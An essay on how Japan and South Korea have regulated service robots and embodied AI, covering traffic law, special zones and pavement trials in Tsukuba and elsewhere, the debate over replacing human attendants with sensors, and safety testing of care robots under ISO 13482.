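# What Japanese and Korean service-robot regulation teaches about governing embodied AI

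## Service robots, embodied AI and the laws they run into

A service robot is a robot that does useful tasks for people or organisations outside industrial manufacturing. It may carry parcels, scrub a station floor, bring plates to a table or help someone out of bed. Because it works among people with no training in handling it, it comes under laws written for pedestrians, cars, factory machines and hospital equipment. Japan has been fitting robots into such laws since 2003 and South Korea since 2008, and the two countries probably have the longest record of the results.

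Delivery robots show how service robots can conflict with existing traffic law. Japan's *Road Traffic Act* (1960), available in English from Japanese Law Translation, defines a sidewalk as the part of a road that curbs or fences set apart for pedestrians, and a delivery robot is not a pedestrian. To use the roadway, it would have to be an approved vehicle with a driver responsible for it, but it has nobody aboard. A two-legged robot fits the law even less well, because no vehicle category resembles it. Japan resolved the problem for small delivery robots only in April 2023, when a revised law allowed them on public roads under remote human monitoring, as TransportXtra's *Automated local delivery robots to begin legal service in Japan* (2023) describes. Before that, developers needed special permission to test them on a street.

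Developers want to test robots on the street because some problems don't show up in a laboratory. Shin Furukawa of the Japanese robot maker Tmsuk, quoted by the blogger Downes, complained that a robot can do wonderful things in the lab and be "useless on the street". For example, the company learned outdoors that "Kids kick robots", so it had to build the lower half stronger. The legal scholar Weng (2018), in *The Ideal and the Reality of Human-Robot Co-Existence*, calls road traffic law the main barrier to robots outdoors, and thinks it plainly unreasonable to make manufacturers develop robots in a closed space when they have to work in an open one. Weng contrasts the attitude behind Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which made someone walk ahead of every motor vehicle to warn the public, with that of setting aside part of the real world for experiments, as Fukuoka did in 2003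 with the first special zone for robots.

The comparison makes the zones look slightly better than they should. Requiring a person with a flag seems absurd now because cars turned out to be worth having, but nobody could be sure of that in 1865. Regulators who meet a new machine do not know whether it will prove worth having either, and much of the Japanese and Korean history is about finding ways to learn this without hurting anyone.

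### What counts as a service robot, and what counts as embodied AI

The robotics vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) classifies robots mainly by use. ISO (2021) defines a service robot as one "in personal use or professional use that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm with at least three axes of movement that does automation work in an industrial environment. The same arm can therefore be an industrial robot in a car plant and a service robot in a café kitchen. A draft revision keeps the service-robot wording, so the distinction will probably remain, even though general-purpose machines will move between the two categories more and more often.

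*Embodied AI* means an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. Korean and Japanese officials more often call it "physical AI". Some service robots contain little AI, such as a floor scrubber that follows a fixed route, and some embodied AI is not a service robot, such as a factory arm that runs on a learned model.

The source of a robot's behaviour matters for regulation. Engineers wrote the routines of most earlier service robots by hand. The delivery robot, for example, uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to the nearest object. Under one rule in its software, it slows down at two metres and stops at half a metre. Under another, it calls a human after thirty seconds at a standstill. An inspector can read those rules, put a box in the robot's way and check the distances with a tape measure. If the robot hits the box, an engineer can look for the faulty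 line of code or the faulty sensor.

To build a learned model, people first record the task being done well, often by steering the robot by remote control. A training algorithm then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's output resembles the recorded examples. In service, the model turns camera images, and perhaps an instruction in words, into movements. If the robot stops for a child, it does so because of its training examples, not because someone wrote a rule. An inspector can learn how reliably it stops only by testing it in many situations, and may have to repeat the tests after the model is retrained.

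Some of these models are *foundation models*, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Chatbots run on them, and robots have begun to. *Foreword WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025), from the industry association the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), singles out "vision-language-action" models such as π0, whose training data can grow as people teleoperate more robots. Many machines combine learned models with conventional controls. A learned model may recognise a pedestrian while a hand-written rule applies the brakes, or a foundation model may move the arms while a separate circuit cuts the power when someone presses the emergency stop button. Engineers call the dependability of these protective controls *functional safety*, and a tester can examine it without understanding the learned model.

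A *software agent*, also called agentic AI, is an AI system without a body of its own that pursues a goal over many steps by using computer tools. For example, it might order the parcel that the robot delivers. Both can use the same kind of foundation model, but brake tests and restrictions on pavement use don't apply to the software agent.

Most robots sold are simpler than discussions of embodied AI suggest. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,500 did transport and logistics work. Sales of full-size humanoids came to about 7,000. The federation adds that most humanoid applications were still specialised and often needed a human operator.

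### Four bodies of law

In the mid-2010s, a Japanese government council reviewed the country's laws for obstacles to robots. Those it listed ranged from the radio and aviation laws to the rules on unauthorised computer access. For a robot that moves on the ground among people, most of the legal obstacles fall into four areas.

*Road traffic law* determines who may travel where, how fast they may go, and who is in control. Its categories assume that every moving thing has a human in it or walking beside it. A driverless robot therefore causes problems even when it is slow and light, because there is nobody to whom the law can assign duties such as giving way, stopping after an accident and reporting it.

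*Workplace safety law* puts duties on employers. Factories traditionally put a robot behind a fence, with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. A robot that serves lunch cannot work behind a fence, so the employer has to rely on *risk assessment*, which means listing the hazards and rating how severe and how likely each one is before choosing protective measures. Workplace safety law protects the waiter from the serving robot but does not cover the diner, who has to rely on other laws.

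*Product safety and medical device law* binds the maker. What it requires depends largely on the *intended use*, meaning the tasks, users and surroundings for which the maker declares and tests the product. A powered suit that helps a care worker lift is an ordinary product with safety requirements. If the maker sells a similar suit as treatment for patients recovering from a stroke, it becomes a medical device, and the maker needs evidence that the treatment works. The international standard ISO 13482 covers non-medical *personal care robots*, its term for mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry a person.

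*Privacy and liability law* mostly applies once the robot is at work. A robot that navigates by camera films whoever walks past, and the images can remain after the job ends. The Korean reporter 설 (2026) warns in *40만대 로봇, 수명 다하면 어디로* that a discarded robot's storage may still hold factory maps and workers' faces and voices. Liability law decides who pays after an injury. The injured person can usually argue that the *operator*, the organisation running the robot, was careless, or that the maker sold a defective product. A defect may be identifiable in a hand-written routine, but with a learned model the two sides may not even agree on what would count as one.

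A single robot can fall under all four of these laws. A machine that carries medicines across a road between two hospital buildings is a road user for forty metres and workplace equipment for the rest of the trip, and it may be filming patients throughout. Different ministries usually administer these laws, so a permit from one does little for a developer held up by another.

### Checking products and supervising use

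Regulators can set rules for a machine before it is sold, or for the people who operate it afterwards. Car law does both, through separate rules. At a meeting on automated driving, recorded in the Digital Agency's *The 5th Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Social Rules*, a member explained that in Japan the Road Traffic Act covers the driver's responsibilities and the Road Transport Vehicle Act covers the manufacturer's. A third set of rules covers the road itself as public infrastructure. Inspectors approve the car, examiners license the driver, and the police monitor how people drive.

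This division stops working without a driver, because someone or something still has to watch for cyclists. Legislators can require the machine to do this and demand proof before sale that it detects cyclists and stops. They can also give the duty to the operator, who must then choose sensible routes, keep a person watching a screen and report accidents. Korea leans towards the first approach for its pavement robots, which it allows once they are certified, while Japan leans towards the second and requires the operator to notify the authorities.

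Checks before sale and supervision in service catch different faults. A check before sale is good at finding, before anyone is hurt, weak brakes, sharp edges, a battery that overheats or an emergency stop that fails. But it assumes that the robot in service is still the same as the one tested and is doing what the maker said it would do. That assumption fails when the wheels wear down, the software is updated or an operator sends the robot past a primary school at closing time. Supervision can catch these problems, but often only after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody reports it and an official has time to read the report.

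*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity, standards or social effects. It also found that standards lagged behind the technology. The number of papers doesn't measure how dangerous humanoids are, but it does suggest that testers have more research to draw on when judging how hard a robot may bump into someone than when judging whether an intruder could take over its controls.

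Five tools come up again and again in both countries:

- A *special zone* ("tokku" in Japanese) is an area where the government relaxes or replaces a named rule for approved activities. The permission belongs to the place, so several developers can use it.
- A *regulatory sandbox* lets a named firm test a product for a limited time under relaxed rules and set conditions. Here the permission belongs to the firm and runs out. Korea's version includes the *demonstration exemption*, a permit to try out a product that existing law forbids or does not cover.
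- *Safety certification* is a finding by an authorised body that a product meets stated safety requirements. It lasts longer than a trial permit and travels with the product.
- Under *notification*, the operator tells an authority what it will run, where and under whose supervision, and may begin unless the authority objects. This is cheap for everyone, and it gives the police a name to call.
- *Compulsory insurance* prevents no accidents directly. It makes sure that a victim gets paid while lawyers argue over whose fault it was, and an insurer who expects to pay has a reason to ask awkward questions beforehand.

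Zones and sandboxes are temporary tools for learning, and on their own they don't change the general law. Certification, notification and insurance can be permanent. A country that has only the temporary tools may run many successful trials and still have no lawful way for a business to operate once they finish.

Cost also matters. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) counts 944 service-robot producers worldwide, of which 80% have no more than 500 employees, and many have not yet brought a product to market. A test fee that a car maker could easily afford can determine whether such a firm launches a product at all.

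### Why Japan and South Korea

Japan and Korea are both short of workers and getting older. Close to three in ten people in Japan are 65 or over, and the share in Korea passed one in five at the end of 2024. Care homes and delivery firms cannot fill their posts, so both governments had a reason to want robots among the public before the machines were quite ready.

Both also make and use robots on a large scale. Korean factories have 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 employees, the highest density in the world, and Japanese factories have 452, compared with a world average of 152, according to federation data in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*. (설's article, from a month earlier, gives 1,220 for Korea.) In 2025 Japan was the third-largest market for new industrial robots, with 36,219 installations, and Korea the fourth, with about 30,000, according to IFR's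 *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Regulators in both places could therefore call on engineers, test laboratories and trade associations that most countries lack. The trade associations also had an interest in rules that favored the industry, so their reports may be biased.

Factory figures are a poor guide to service robots, though, and good national numbers on service robots are hard to find. The Japan Robot Association's annual report (日本ロボット工業会, *2025年度事業報告書*, 2026) provides an indirect measure for Japan. Small firms there can get a subsidy to buy labour-saving machines from an official catalogue. At the end of March 2026, the part of the catalogue that the association vets listed 78 models, including 42 palletising robots, which stack goods, 14 cleaning robots and three serving robots. These figures count the models available with the subsidy, so they don't show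 how many robots are in use.

The closest Korean figure is a poorer match. 설 puts the number of industrial robots in use in the country at about 400,000, but that excludes the machines in restaurants and hospitals. An official at the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement, the state agency for the sector, told the reporter that robots differ too much in shape, purpose and parts for a single statistical category to track them from sale to disposal. An accident count is little help in judging the rules without the number of robots in use.

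Japan and Korea are useful to study because they started early. Waseda University's two-legged robots walked on public roads in Fukuoka between 2004 and 2007, and Korea passed a law devoted to intelligent robots in 2008. Enough time has passed for some of what followed to fail or become ordinary law.

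## Japan's robot special zones since 2003

Waseda University could walk its robots through Fukuoka in 2004 because the city was in a special zone. Under the Act on Special Zones for Structural Reform, which the Japanese parliament passed in 2002, a local government applies for a zone and names the national rule it wants relief from. If the relief causes no harm, the national government can extend it to the whole country, and the zone is no longer needed. Robots are a small part of this work. According to minutes from the government's zone headquarters, 構造改革特別区域推進本部 (2015), the committee that assessed a robot exemption in March 2015 also discussed number plates, the deer-hunting season and electric fuses that afternoon.

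After the Fukuoka zone, which also included Kitakyushu, robot zones opened in Osaka, Gifu, Kanagawa and Tsukuba. Tsukuba is a planned science city north-east of Tokyo that also houses a test laboratory for robot safety. Its zone is unusually well documented, with papers covering the procedure from beginning to end.

### From a city's request to a national rule

The procedure starts with an open call for requests. In the autumn of 2009 the zone headquarters gave local authorities a month to respond, and Tsukuba submitted a request about riding robots. The best known of these is the Segway, a two-wheeled platform that a standing rider steers by leaning. According to *搭乗型移動支援ロボットの公道走行実証実験特区要望について* (国土交通省, 2010), a transport ministry paper, vehicle law classed such a machine as a car or a moped, depending on its motor power, and kept it off public roads unless it met the safety standards for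 that class. Tsukuba wanted the machines to count as light vehicles, like electrically assisted bicycles, or as powered walking aids, on selected pavements.

The ministries that administer the rules then reply. Tsukuba had asked for a new legal status for riding robots, but the National Police Agency and the transport ministry agreed only to allow *experiments* with them on certain roads in the zone, with safety measures, and left their legal class unchanged. The city was still arguing about this difference in 2025.

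Next, the national government approves the zone and the ministries issue the exemption. Tsukuba got approval in March 2011 for two districts around the city centre.

Even after approval, a robot trial on the pavement needs a permit from the local police station. Article 77 of the Road Traffic Act requires a permit for any use of a road that seriously affects other traffic, such as a festival or a film shoot. Prefectures include robot trials because nobody has yet established that the machines are safe, according to the National Police Agency (警察庁) briefing *歩道走行型ロボットの公道実証実験の取扱いについて* (2026). The station chief must grant the permit if the trial will not obstruct traffic, if conditions attached to the permit would remove the obstruction, or if public benefit or social custom justifies the trial. Those permit conditions contain most of the practical safety regulation.

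After some years, the ministries report any harm they have found, and an evaluation committee recommends what to do with the exemption. It may stay inside the zones for now, as the committee decided in 2011 for a foreign trainee scheme in which labour law had been breached. If the committee recommends extending the exemption beyond the zones, the ministries copy it into the general rules and repeal the zone version.

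### Walking robots in Fukuoka

Waseda's Takanishi Laboratory tested two robots in the Fukuoka zone. WL-16RII was a pair of legs that could carry a seated person, a step towards a walking wheelchair. WABIAN-2R was a roughly human-sized humanoid. The laboratory's tests ran at several places in the zone until 2007 and were the world's first of two-legged robots on public roads. The police had issued special instructions for robot experiments on public roads when the zone opened in 2003, and they set out a permit procedure in 2006.

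The two machines raised different legal problems. Traffic law treats someone in an electric wheelchair as a pedestrian, but its drafters had wheels in mind. Vehicle law defines a motor vehicle as an implement made to move over land by a motor, without rails or overhead wires. Read literally, that definition covers a pair of powered legs with a seat, which would then need a horn, mirrors and a rear reflector. The humanoid carried nobody, so it raised the same problem as a driverless delivery robot. A road-use permit let the laboratory go ahead without resolving these questions, but it did little to settle the law.

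Two-legged robots can also fall on sloping or bumpy pavements. In those years the laboratory was developing feet to help its robots stay upright on uneven ground. A wheeled robot that loses power normally stops where it is, but a walking robot may topple onto someone nearby. The police criteria for pavement robots now require an emergency stop device. That is not enough for a walking robot, because the maker also has to show what the robot does after it stops.

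Walking robots have made little legal progress since then. The police briefing describes two 2024 trials of walking robots as substitutes for security guards, held in Tokoname and Nagoya in Aichi Prefecture. In one, a person steered the robot manually along a pavement. In the other, the organisers tested whether a robot could walk by itself in a terminal's drop-off lane and use a pedestrian crossing. Both times they separated the robot from ordinary traffic with cones or similar barriers. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the trials showed little about how a walking robot copes in a crowd.

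Developers no longer need a special zone to apply for a trial of a pavement robot. Under criteria that the police agency issued in April 2023, any police station can permit one, normally for up to six months. The developer must first have tested the robot off public roads in the situations it is likely to meet. Before a robot runs by itself or out of its operator's sight, the police watch it run on the actual route. After an accident, the developer must suspend the trial, along with trials of any other robot that might have the same fault. The developer must also be able to pay compensation, for example through insurance.

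### Segways in Tsukuba

Tsukuba's road trials began in June 2011. Crime-prevention patrols, tour groups and commuters rode Segways, while developers rode other machines that steered themselves. According to つくば市's *搭乗型移動支援ロボットの社会実装プロジェクト* (2015), the city's own account of the project, each trial needed a police permit and a separate relaxation of the vehicle safety standards. The machines had to keep to designated routes, such as paths for pedestrians and cyclists at least three metres wide, and a safety attendant had to accompany them. Until December 2014 the attendant had to be on foot, which made it hard to keep up with machines that could travel at 10 km/h. After that, attendants could ride too, if earlier trials had shown that they could do their job safely from that machine.

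By September 2014 the city had recorded 498 trial days, 1,654 participants and 12,793 kilometres, or about 26 kilometres per trial day, with no accidents and no notable near misses. About three quarters or more of the passers-by it surveyed approved of robots on the pavement. The city concluded that robots that people ride could share a pavement with pedestrians as long as the riders were trained and slowed down near people.

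The transport ministry's *道路運送車両の保安基準、道路運送車両法施行規則等の一部改正等について* (国土交通省, 2015) reports that the authorities had found no harm from three years of trials in Tsukuba and elsewhere. In August 2025, Tsukuba's mayor, Tatsuo Igarashi, told a government hearing that the trials had covered about 30,000 kilometres since 2011 without an accident, according to the Cabinet Office transcript, *国家戦略特区等ワーキンググループ ヒアリング（議事録）* (内閣府, 2025).

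A statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible accident rate after a clean record at three divided by the distance travelled. For 30,000 kilometres, that is one accident per 10,000 kilometres, a distance that someone riding ten kilometres a day would cover in less than three years. The record therefore rules out the worst fears of 2011, that Segways would regularly knock people down, but not an accident rate that few cities would accept from a popular form of transport. The conditions were also favourable, with trained riders, wide paths and an attendant on every trip.

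### What spread to the rest of Japan

On 26 March 2015 the evaluation committee recommended extending the riding-robot exemption to the whole country. Its reasons were that the ministries had found no harm, firms had gained know-how for commercial use, and employment in robot-related industry had risen. The ministries asked to continue monitoring safety. A subcommittee had reviewed the case beforehand, and 構造改革特別区域推進本部 (the Headquarters for the Promotion of Special Zones for Structural Reform) records no questions from members before the full committee approved it.

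The transport ministry changed the rules on 10 July 2015. The new vehicle class covers machines for one rider, up to about 150 centimetres long and 70 wide, with a top speed of 10 km/h, and the ministry can relax the usual requirements for equipment such as horns and mirrors. The ministry said the national exemption had the same content and conditions as the one in the zone. Because the zone had allowed only experiments, the national exemption did too, and private owners still could not ride Segways on public roads for everyday travel.

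For towns that wanted to hold their own trials, 関東運輸局's *搭乗型移動支援ロボット認定申請の手引き* (2015), a guide from the transport bureau for the Tokyo region, covers a local council, an application to relax the vehicle standards and regular reports. 国土交通省's *講ずることとする新たな規制の特例措置の内容の公表* opened the police permit to private companies as well, if they had a government-approved business plan, the local authority cooperated and agreement with residents and road users was possible. 鹿児島県警察, the police of Kagoshima Prefecture, later announced that firms which had already run such trials safely could organise more, and that trials could also take place on some streets closed to cars.

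The police criteria have become detailed. 警察庁's *時速６kmを超える搭乗型移動支援ロボットの歩道通行について* (2025) lists them for riding robots that can exceed 6 km/h:

- The pavement must be about three metres wide, with about two metres left over outside the trial area.
- At the busiest hour, no more than 120 pedestrians and cyclists may pass per metre of width.
- The trial must avoid times when many small children are about.
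- Riders need a driving licence that matches the machine, plus training.
- An attendant must stand where a collision is likely or stay close to each machine.

For businesses, the repeated reviews were as much of a burden as the conditions. In *移動・物流分野に関するヒアリング* (2021), Tsukuba City (つくば市) complained that officials reviewed every vehicle individually, even if they had already approved the same model with the same modification, and asked for simple notification in such cases. Experimental permits treat each machine as an unknown, which makes sense for the first Segway but little sense after dozens have been reviewed.

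In 2015, the city had proposed avoiding these problems by treating riding robots as pedestrians, like electric wheelchairs, and letting them go anywhere at any time. The 2023 road traffic rules did this for small vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h. Anything faster is still legally a moped and needs a permit to use the pavement.

### Counting products in Sagami

The Sagami Robot Industry Special Zone in Kanagawa Prefecture, south-west of Tokyo, dates from February 2013. It belongs to a later type, the comprehensive special zone, which combines exemptions with subsidies, tax relief and loans. The prefecture finds places for trials, brings small manufacturers together with robot companies, helps care homes and shops try robots, and uses the cartoon robot Astro Boy to promote the zone. According to 神奈川県's *さがみロボット産業特区* (2026), 82 products from the zone had reached the market by March 2026. The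 prefecture's examples include a cleaning robot, a disaster-response drone and a robot that displays advertisements.

Kanagawa Prefecture's official plan for its robot zone, *地域活性化総合特別区域計画*, sets targets of 30 new products and 300 trials for the five years from April 2023. For fiscal 2024, the national review panel (総合特別区域評価・調査検討会) gave the zone full marks on all six of its own progress indicators. New products reached 275% of the target, trials 118%, and the number of people who had tried a robot 390%. The other three indicators count sites that use robots, participating small firms, and companies the prefecture has attracted.

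None of the six tracks safety. The panel scored financial support and local initiatives but gave no score for projects that use regulatory exemptions. On that evidence, Sagami in 2024 was mainly a programme of industrial support. Such a programme may be worth having, since many prototypes never find buyers, but the count of 82 products does not show what happens when robots work among the public.

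### Promotion or safety learning

Critics can fairly object that the zones exist to promote an industry, and that safety learning is a by-product. The summary of the Tsukuba plan in 内閣府's *つくばモビリティロボット実験特区* begins with the aim of fostering a next-generation robot industry, and the committee that extended the exemption counted new jobs among its benefits. In Tsukuba, the city that wanted the robots on its pavements also organised trials, collected the accident reports and drew the conclusions. I would not call any of this improper, but a city that hopes for a clean safety record is not the ideal organisation to collect and assess the accident reports.

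Defenders can argue, as Tmsuk did, that some problems show up only on the street. Nobody can measure in a laboratory how often pedestrians step out without looking, or whether people will mind meeting a Segway on the way to work. The Tsukuba plan named three such subjects: the social usefulness of the machines, how well they mixed with pedestrians, and the safety of riders in real surroundings. The survey of passers-by and the 30,000 kilometres are both evidence of this kind.

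The reply is right about what zones can produce, but they have produced less than that, because for years the organisers mainly counted kilometres and accidents. An engineer can't learn what to improve from a count of zero accidents, or tell which of the conditions kept it at zero. Tsukuba had this problem when it tried to remove the attendants.

### The attendant problem, 2022 to 2026

The newest type of zone is the national strategic zone, which the central government has used since 2013 for reforms it wants to lead itself. Tsukuba joined in 2022 as a "Super City", a category that requires a city to show that residents support the plan. That September the city proposed letting small one-person vehicles travel on pavements at 10 km/h instead of 6, without an attendant or individual permits.

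The city was thinking of customers of its sharing service for such vehicles, which it has run as a trial since February 2024. In a survey reported by つくば市 (2025), 59% of 323 riders found the vehicles too slow. A sharing service would make no commercial sense if an employee had to accompany every customer.

The city proposed replacing the attendant with what it calls a digital attendant. It uses satellite positioning to limit the vehicle to 6 km/h in narrow or crowded places. A laser scanner also slows the vehicle to 6 km/h when someone enters a strip ahead of it seven metres long and two metres wide. If someone comes within three metres, in a strip one metre wide, the vehicle stops by itself.

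This worked on a closed course in March 2025, except that a vehicle travelling at 10 km/h would hit a person who came in from the side less than 3.4 metres ahead. At the August hearing the police pointed out that the Japanese standard for electric wheelchairs requires them to stop within 1.5 metres on level ground, and asked whether the scanner could react to a wider area. Igarashi answered that the wheelchair figure leaves out the distance covered before the brakes engage. Detecting every such person in time would require a detection area 6.6 metres across, wider than almost any path, and the vehicle would stop for anyone coming the other way. The chairman, the economist Masayuki Nakagawa, calculated that a vehicle covers three metres in about 1.1 seconds at 10 km/h and 1.8 seconds at 6 km/h, and doubted that the extra 0.7 seconds would save anyone.

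The mayor also said that since 2011 the human attendants, who could not physically stop a machine, had called out warnings to the rider. Igarashi took this as proof that the digital version was at least as safe, which doesn't quite follow. Every trip had an attendant, so the record can't be used to tell whether the warnings made a difference. The police would have learned more from a few hundred supervised kilometres with the attendants further and further away than from another ten thousand with them alongside.

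The panel was more concerned that nobody had decided what test result would be good enough. Igarashi complained that new issues and conditions kept appearing during and after the tests. Takafumi Ochiai, a lawyer on the panel, asked the police to agree on the design and the pass mark before the next trial, with the Cabinet Office present, and the police official, Kazuo Izawa, accepted the principle. Noboru Koshizuka, a computer scientist on the panel, warned against demanding zero risk, because older people who find the vehicles too slow may instead ride bicycles they can no longer control. But the police also made a fair point that pedestrians never chose to share the pavement with faster machines and need at least the protection they have now.

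The city planned the next trial for about October 2025. Forty volunteers of different ages, each with a human attendant, would cover some 500 kilometres on the city's pedestrian decks. The plan included logging every sudden approach and every reaction of the control system, and the police asked for the number of emergency stops and the accuracy of the warnings. The distance is far too short to measure an accident rate, but researchers could use such a log to work out how often people actually step out within 3.4 metres, which neither the closed course nor the earlier accident count could show.

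つくば市's *つくばスーパーサイエンスシティ構想の取組状況* (2026), a progress report from May, still listed the change in the speed rule as a future step. The city planned to open the full sharing service in October 2026, with parking bays on the street under a zone exemption.

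## ISO 13482 and the testing of care robots in Japan

In the Tsukuba pavement trials, the city and the police did not agree beforehand on what test result would be good enough. Makers of care robots have had something closer to a pass mark since February 2014, when ISO published ISO 13482, its first safety standard for service robots. The standard gives makers a method for working out how safe a robot has to be, but it sets few limits to test the robot against, and many of the complaints about it stem from that shortage.

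### What the standard requires

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) focuses on three types of machine. A *mobile servant robot* moves about and fetches things or gives information. A *physical assistant robot* supports a person's body or adds to their strength, for example as a powered suit. A *person carrier robot* transports people, normally at low speed and in pedestrian areas. These types were the closest to the market at the time, according to ISO (2019), a technical report with guidelines for applying the standard. Makers of other personal care robots can also follow the standard.

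ISO 13482 does not apply to toys, industrial robots, medical devices, military or police robots, robots that fly or float, or anything faster than 20 km/h. The standard covers a person carrier robot such as a Segway inside an airport, but the same robot becomes a road vehicle on a public road, so traffic law applies to it on a pavement in Tsukuba.

For each hazard, the maker has to consider protective measures in a fixed order:

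1. *Inherently safe design* removes or weakens the hazard itself, for instance with a rounded edge or a motor too weak to crush a hand.
2. *Protective devices*, such as a sensor that stops an arm, are allowed only where design cannot reduce the risk enough.
3. *Information for use* means warnings, markings and manuals. It deals with whatever risk is left and cannot replace the other two.

After each round of risk reduction, the maker assesses the remaining risk and repeats the process if it is still too high. It makes sense to make the design safer before relying on sensors or care workers, because a weak motor limits the robot's force even when a sensor is dirty or the care worker is new.

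The maker also decides how much risk is acceptable. ISO's guidelines define this as the level people accept in a given context under society's current values, which leaves room for disagreement. But if someone uses the robot as intended and one of its autonomous decisions causes harm, the standard assumes that the maker is fully responsible. The guidelines give the low autonomy of robots at the time as the reason, and later editions are expected to say more. Courts decide who pays after an accident, but a designer who follows the standard cannot count on blaming the user for this kind of harm.

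### From bed to wheelchair

Suppose a maker wants to sell a wheeled machine with two padded arms. A care worker slides the arms under a resident and presses a button. The machine lifts the resident, rolls two metres and lowers them into a wheelchair. The machine and its ratings are invented, but the steps follow the standard and its guidelines.

The maker first sets limits on who will use the machine, where and for what. This one might be for flat indoor floors and residents of up to 100 kilograms, with a trained care worker always in the room. The guidelines give the example of a 150-kilogram robot that fetches things for older people at home. Its makers have ruled out knives and very hot objects, partly to make the risks easier to estimate. Because people may not respect the limits, the maker also has to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a care worker walking away during a lift to answer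 another bell.

Next comes the list of hazards, for which an annex to the standard serves as a checklist. For this machine it would include at least the following:

- An arm traps a hand against the bed rail or presses too hard on the chest.
- The machine tips over while it is carrying the resident.
- The power fails and the arms drop.
- The base rolls away while the resident's leg is still caught in the bedding.
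- The software wrongly registers the resident as seated, and the arms withdraw.
- The lift damages fragile skin or frightens the resident.

Some of these hazards need a design measure. Cutting the power, which makes most machines safe, could drop the resident, so the arms need a brake or gear that locks without power, and the care worker needs a way to lower them by hand. The risk of the base rolling away too early is harder to remove by design, so the maker adds a stop function. When a sensor or button triggers it, the base and arms halt and the resident is held in place.

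The maker then has to decide how reliable that function must be. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the control systems of machinery, provides a *risk graph* with three questions. How serious is the likely injury? How often, or for how long, is someone exposed to the hazard? Can the person avoid the harm once something goes wrong? The answers lead to a *required performance level* from a, the least demanding, to e:

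| Likely injury | Exposure | Avoidable | Hardly avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

A fall from the arms could break a hip, so the injury is serious. Exposure is frequent because someone is almost always in the machine when it runs, even though each resident spends only a few minutes a day in it. The resident can't get away. The stop function therefore needs level e.

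The maker can lower that requirement by changing the machine. If it moves slowly, and only while the care worker holds down a button, the worker has time to notice the trapped leg and let go. This makes the harm avoidable, so the requirement falls to d. The requirement would fall to b if the worst likely injury were a bruise, but an assessor should be skeptical of that claim when the residents are in their nineties. The standard also recommends levels for typical robots, and a maker who arrives at a lower level must document substantial reasons for it.

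The letters correspond to failure rates. At level d, the stop function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and at level e less than one per ten million. A thousand machines that each run for two hours a day add up to 730,000 hours a year. Together they would have about 0.7 dangerous failures a year at the upper limit for d, and about one every 14 years at the upper limit for e. At level b they could have seven a year. Someone gets hurt only if the stop function is needed before anyone notices the fault, but in a machine that lifts people all day, it may be needed soon.

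Such rates are too low for a laboratory to confirm by pressing the button. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the Tsukuba kilometres, showing a rate below one in a million per hour would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a single machine. Engineers instead calculate the rate from failure data for the parts, the number of independent circuits that can each stop the machine, and the share of faults that the machine's self-checks catch.

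### What a laboratory can test

Laboratory tests show whether the protective measures work on an actual machine. ISO (2020), a second technical report, describes methods for this, and the maker picks those that fit the risk assessment. For the bed-to-wheelchair machine, a sensible selection would include these:

- *Force control.* The tester measures how hard the arms press, both in a normal lift and against something that should not be there.
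- *Static stability.* A loaded machine has to stay upright in its most awkward position.
- *Protective stop.* The tester puts an obstacle in the way of the moving base and measures the distance at which it stops.
- *Loss of communication.* If the care worker uses a wireless remote control, the tester cuts the signal in mid-lift.
- *Electromagnetic immunity.* The tester checks that interference from other equipment does not upset the controls.

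To check the stop function, the tester could put a dummy of the maximum weight in the arms, trigger the stop at several heights and measure how far the arms travel afterwards. If the machine has two stopping circuits, as is common at level d, the tester can disconnect one and repeat the test.

The report specifies that tests use a fully charged robot at an air temperature of 10 to 30 °C and, where applicable, under the worst operating conditions. Dummies replace people where possible. If a person has to take part, a safety harness hung from an overhead rail can catch them. In a collision test, the laboratory may disconnect the obstacle sensor to find out what happens when the sensor fails. Testers measure the voltage on parts that a user can touch, first on a new robot and then on one that has had a lifetime's use.

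ISO acknowledges that in 2020 few people had tried these methods, and that too few laboratories worldwide could run them to allow a formal comparison, in which several laboratories test the same item. Two laboratories might therefore have reached different results for the same robot.

### How Japan built its testing system

In 2009, the Japanese government started a national project on lifestyle-support robots, which developed test methods and a certification scheme while ISO 13482 was still being written. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large public research body, set up the Robot Safety Center in Tsukuba for this work. AIST's *Project for developing and evaluating efficacy and safety standards* calls the center the first place in the world to offer advice, tests and evaluations of robot safety. It also lists ISO 13482 among AIST's own achievements,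 although an international committee wrote the standard.

Japan still influenced the rules. *ISO to adopt nursing-care robot safety standards* (Robohub, July 2013) reported that ISO would base global standards for care robots on criteria from the Japanese government. The first set would cover help with walking, using the toilet and lifting patients, as well as monitoring people with dementia. ISO 13482 appeared seven months later and is organised by type of machine and hazard instead of by care task, so the criteria did not carry over as directly as the report suggested.

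The Japan Quality Assurance Organization (JQA), an independent certification body, certified the first two machines under ISO 13482, both of them Japanese. In February 2013 it certified Cyberdyne's HAL, a powered suit, against a draft of the standard. A year later it certified Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed with one half that separates to become a reclining electric wheelchair, against the published text. By about 2015, AIST credited the centre with seven certified robots, and four of the companies had begun to sell theirs.

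Seven is a small number for a national project, though most makers of care robots were still at the prototype stage. No comparable figure exists for today, partly because certification is voluntary and private bodies in several countries offer it.

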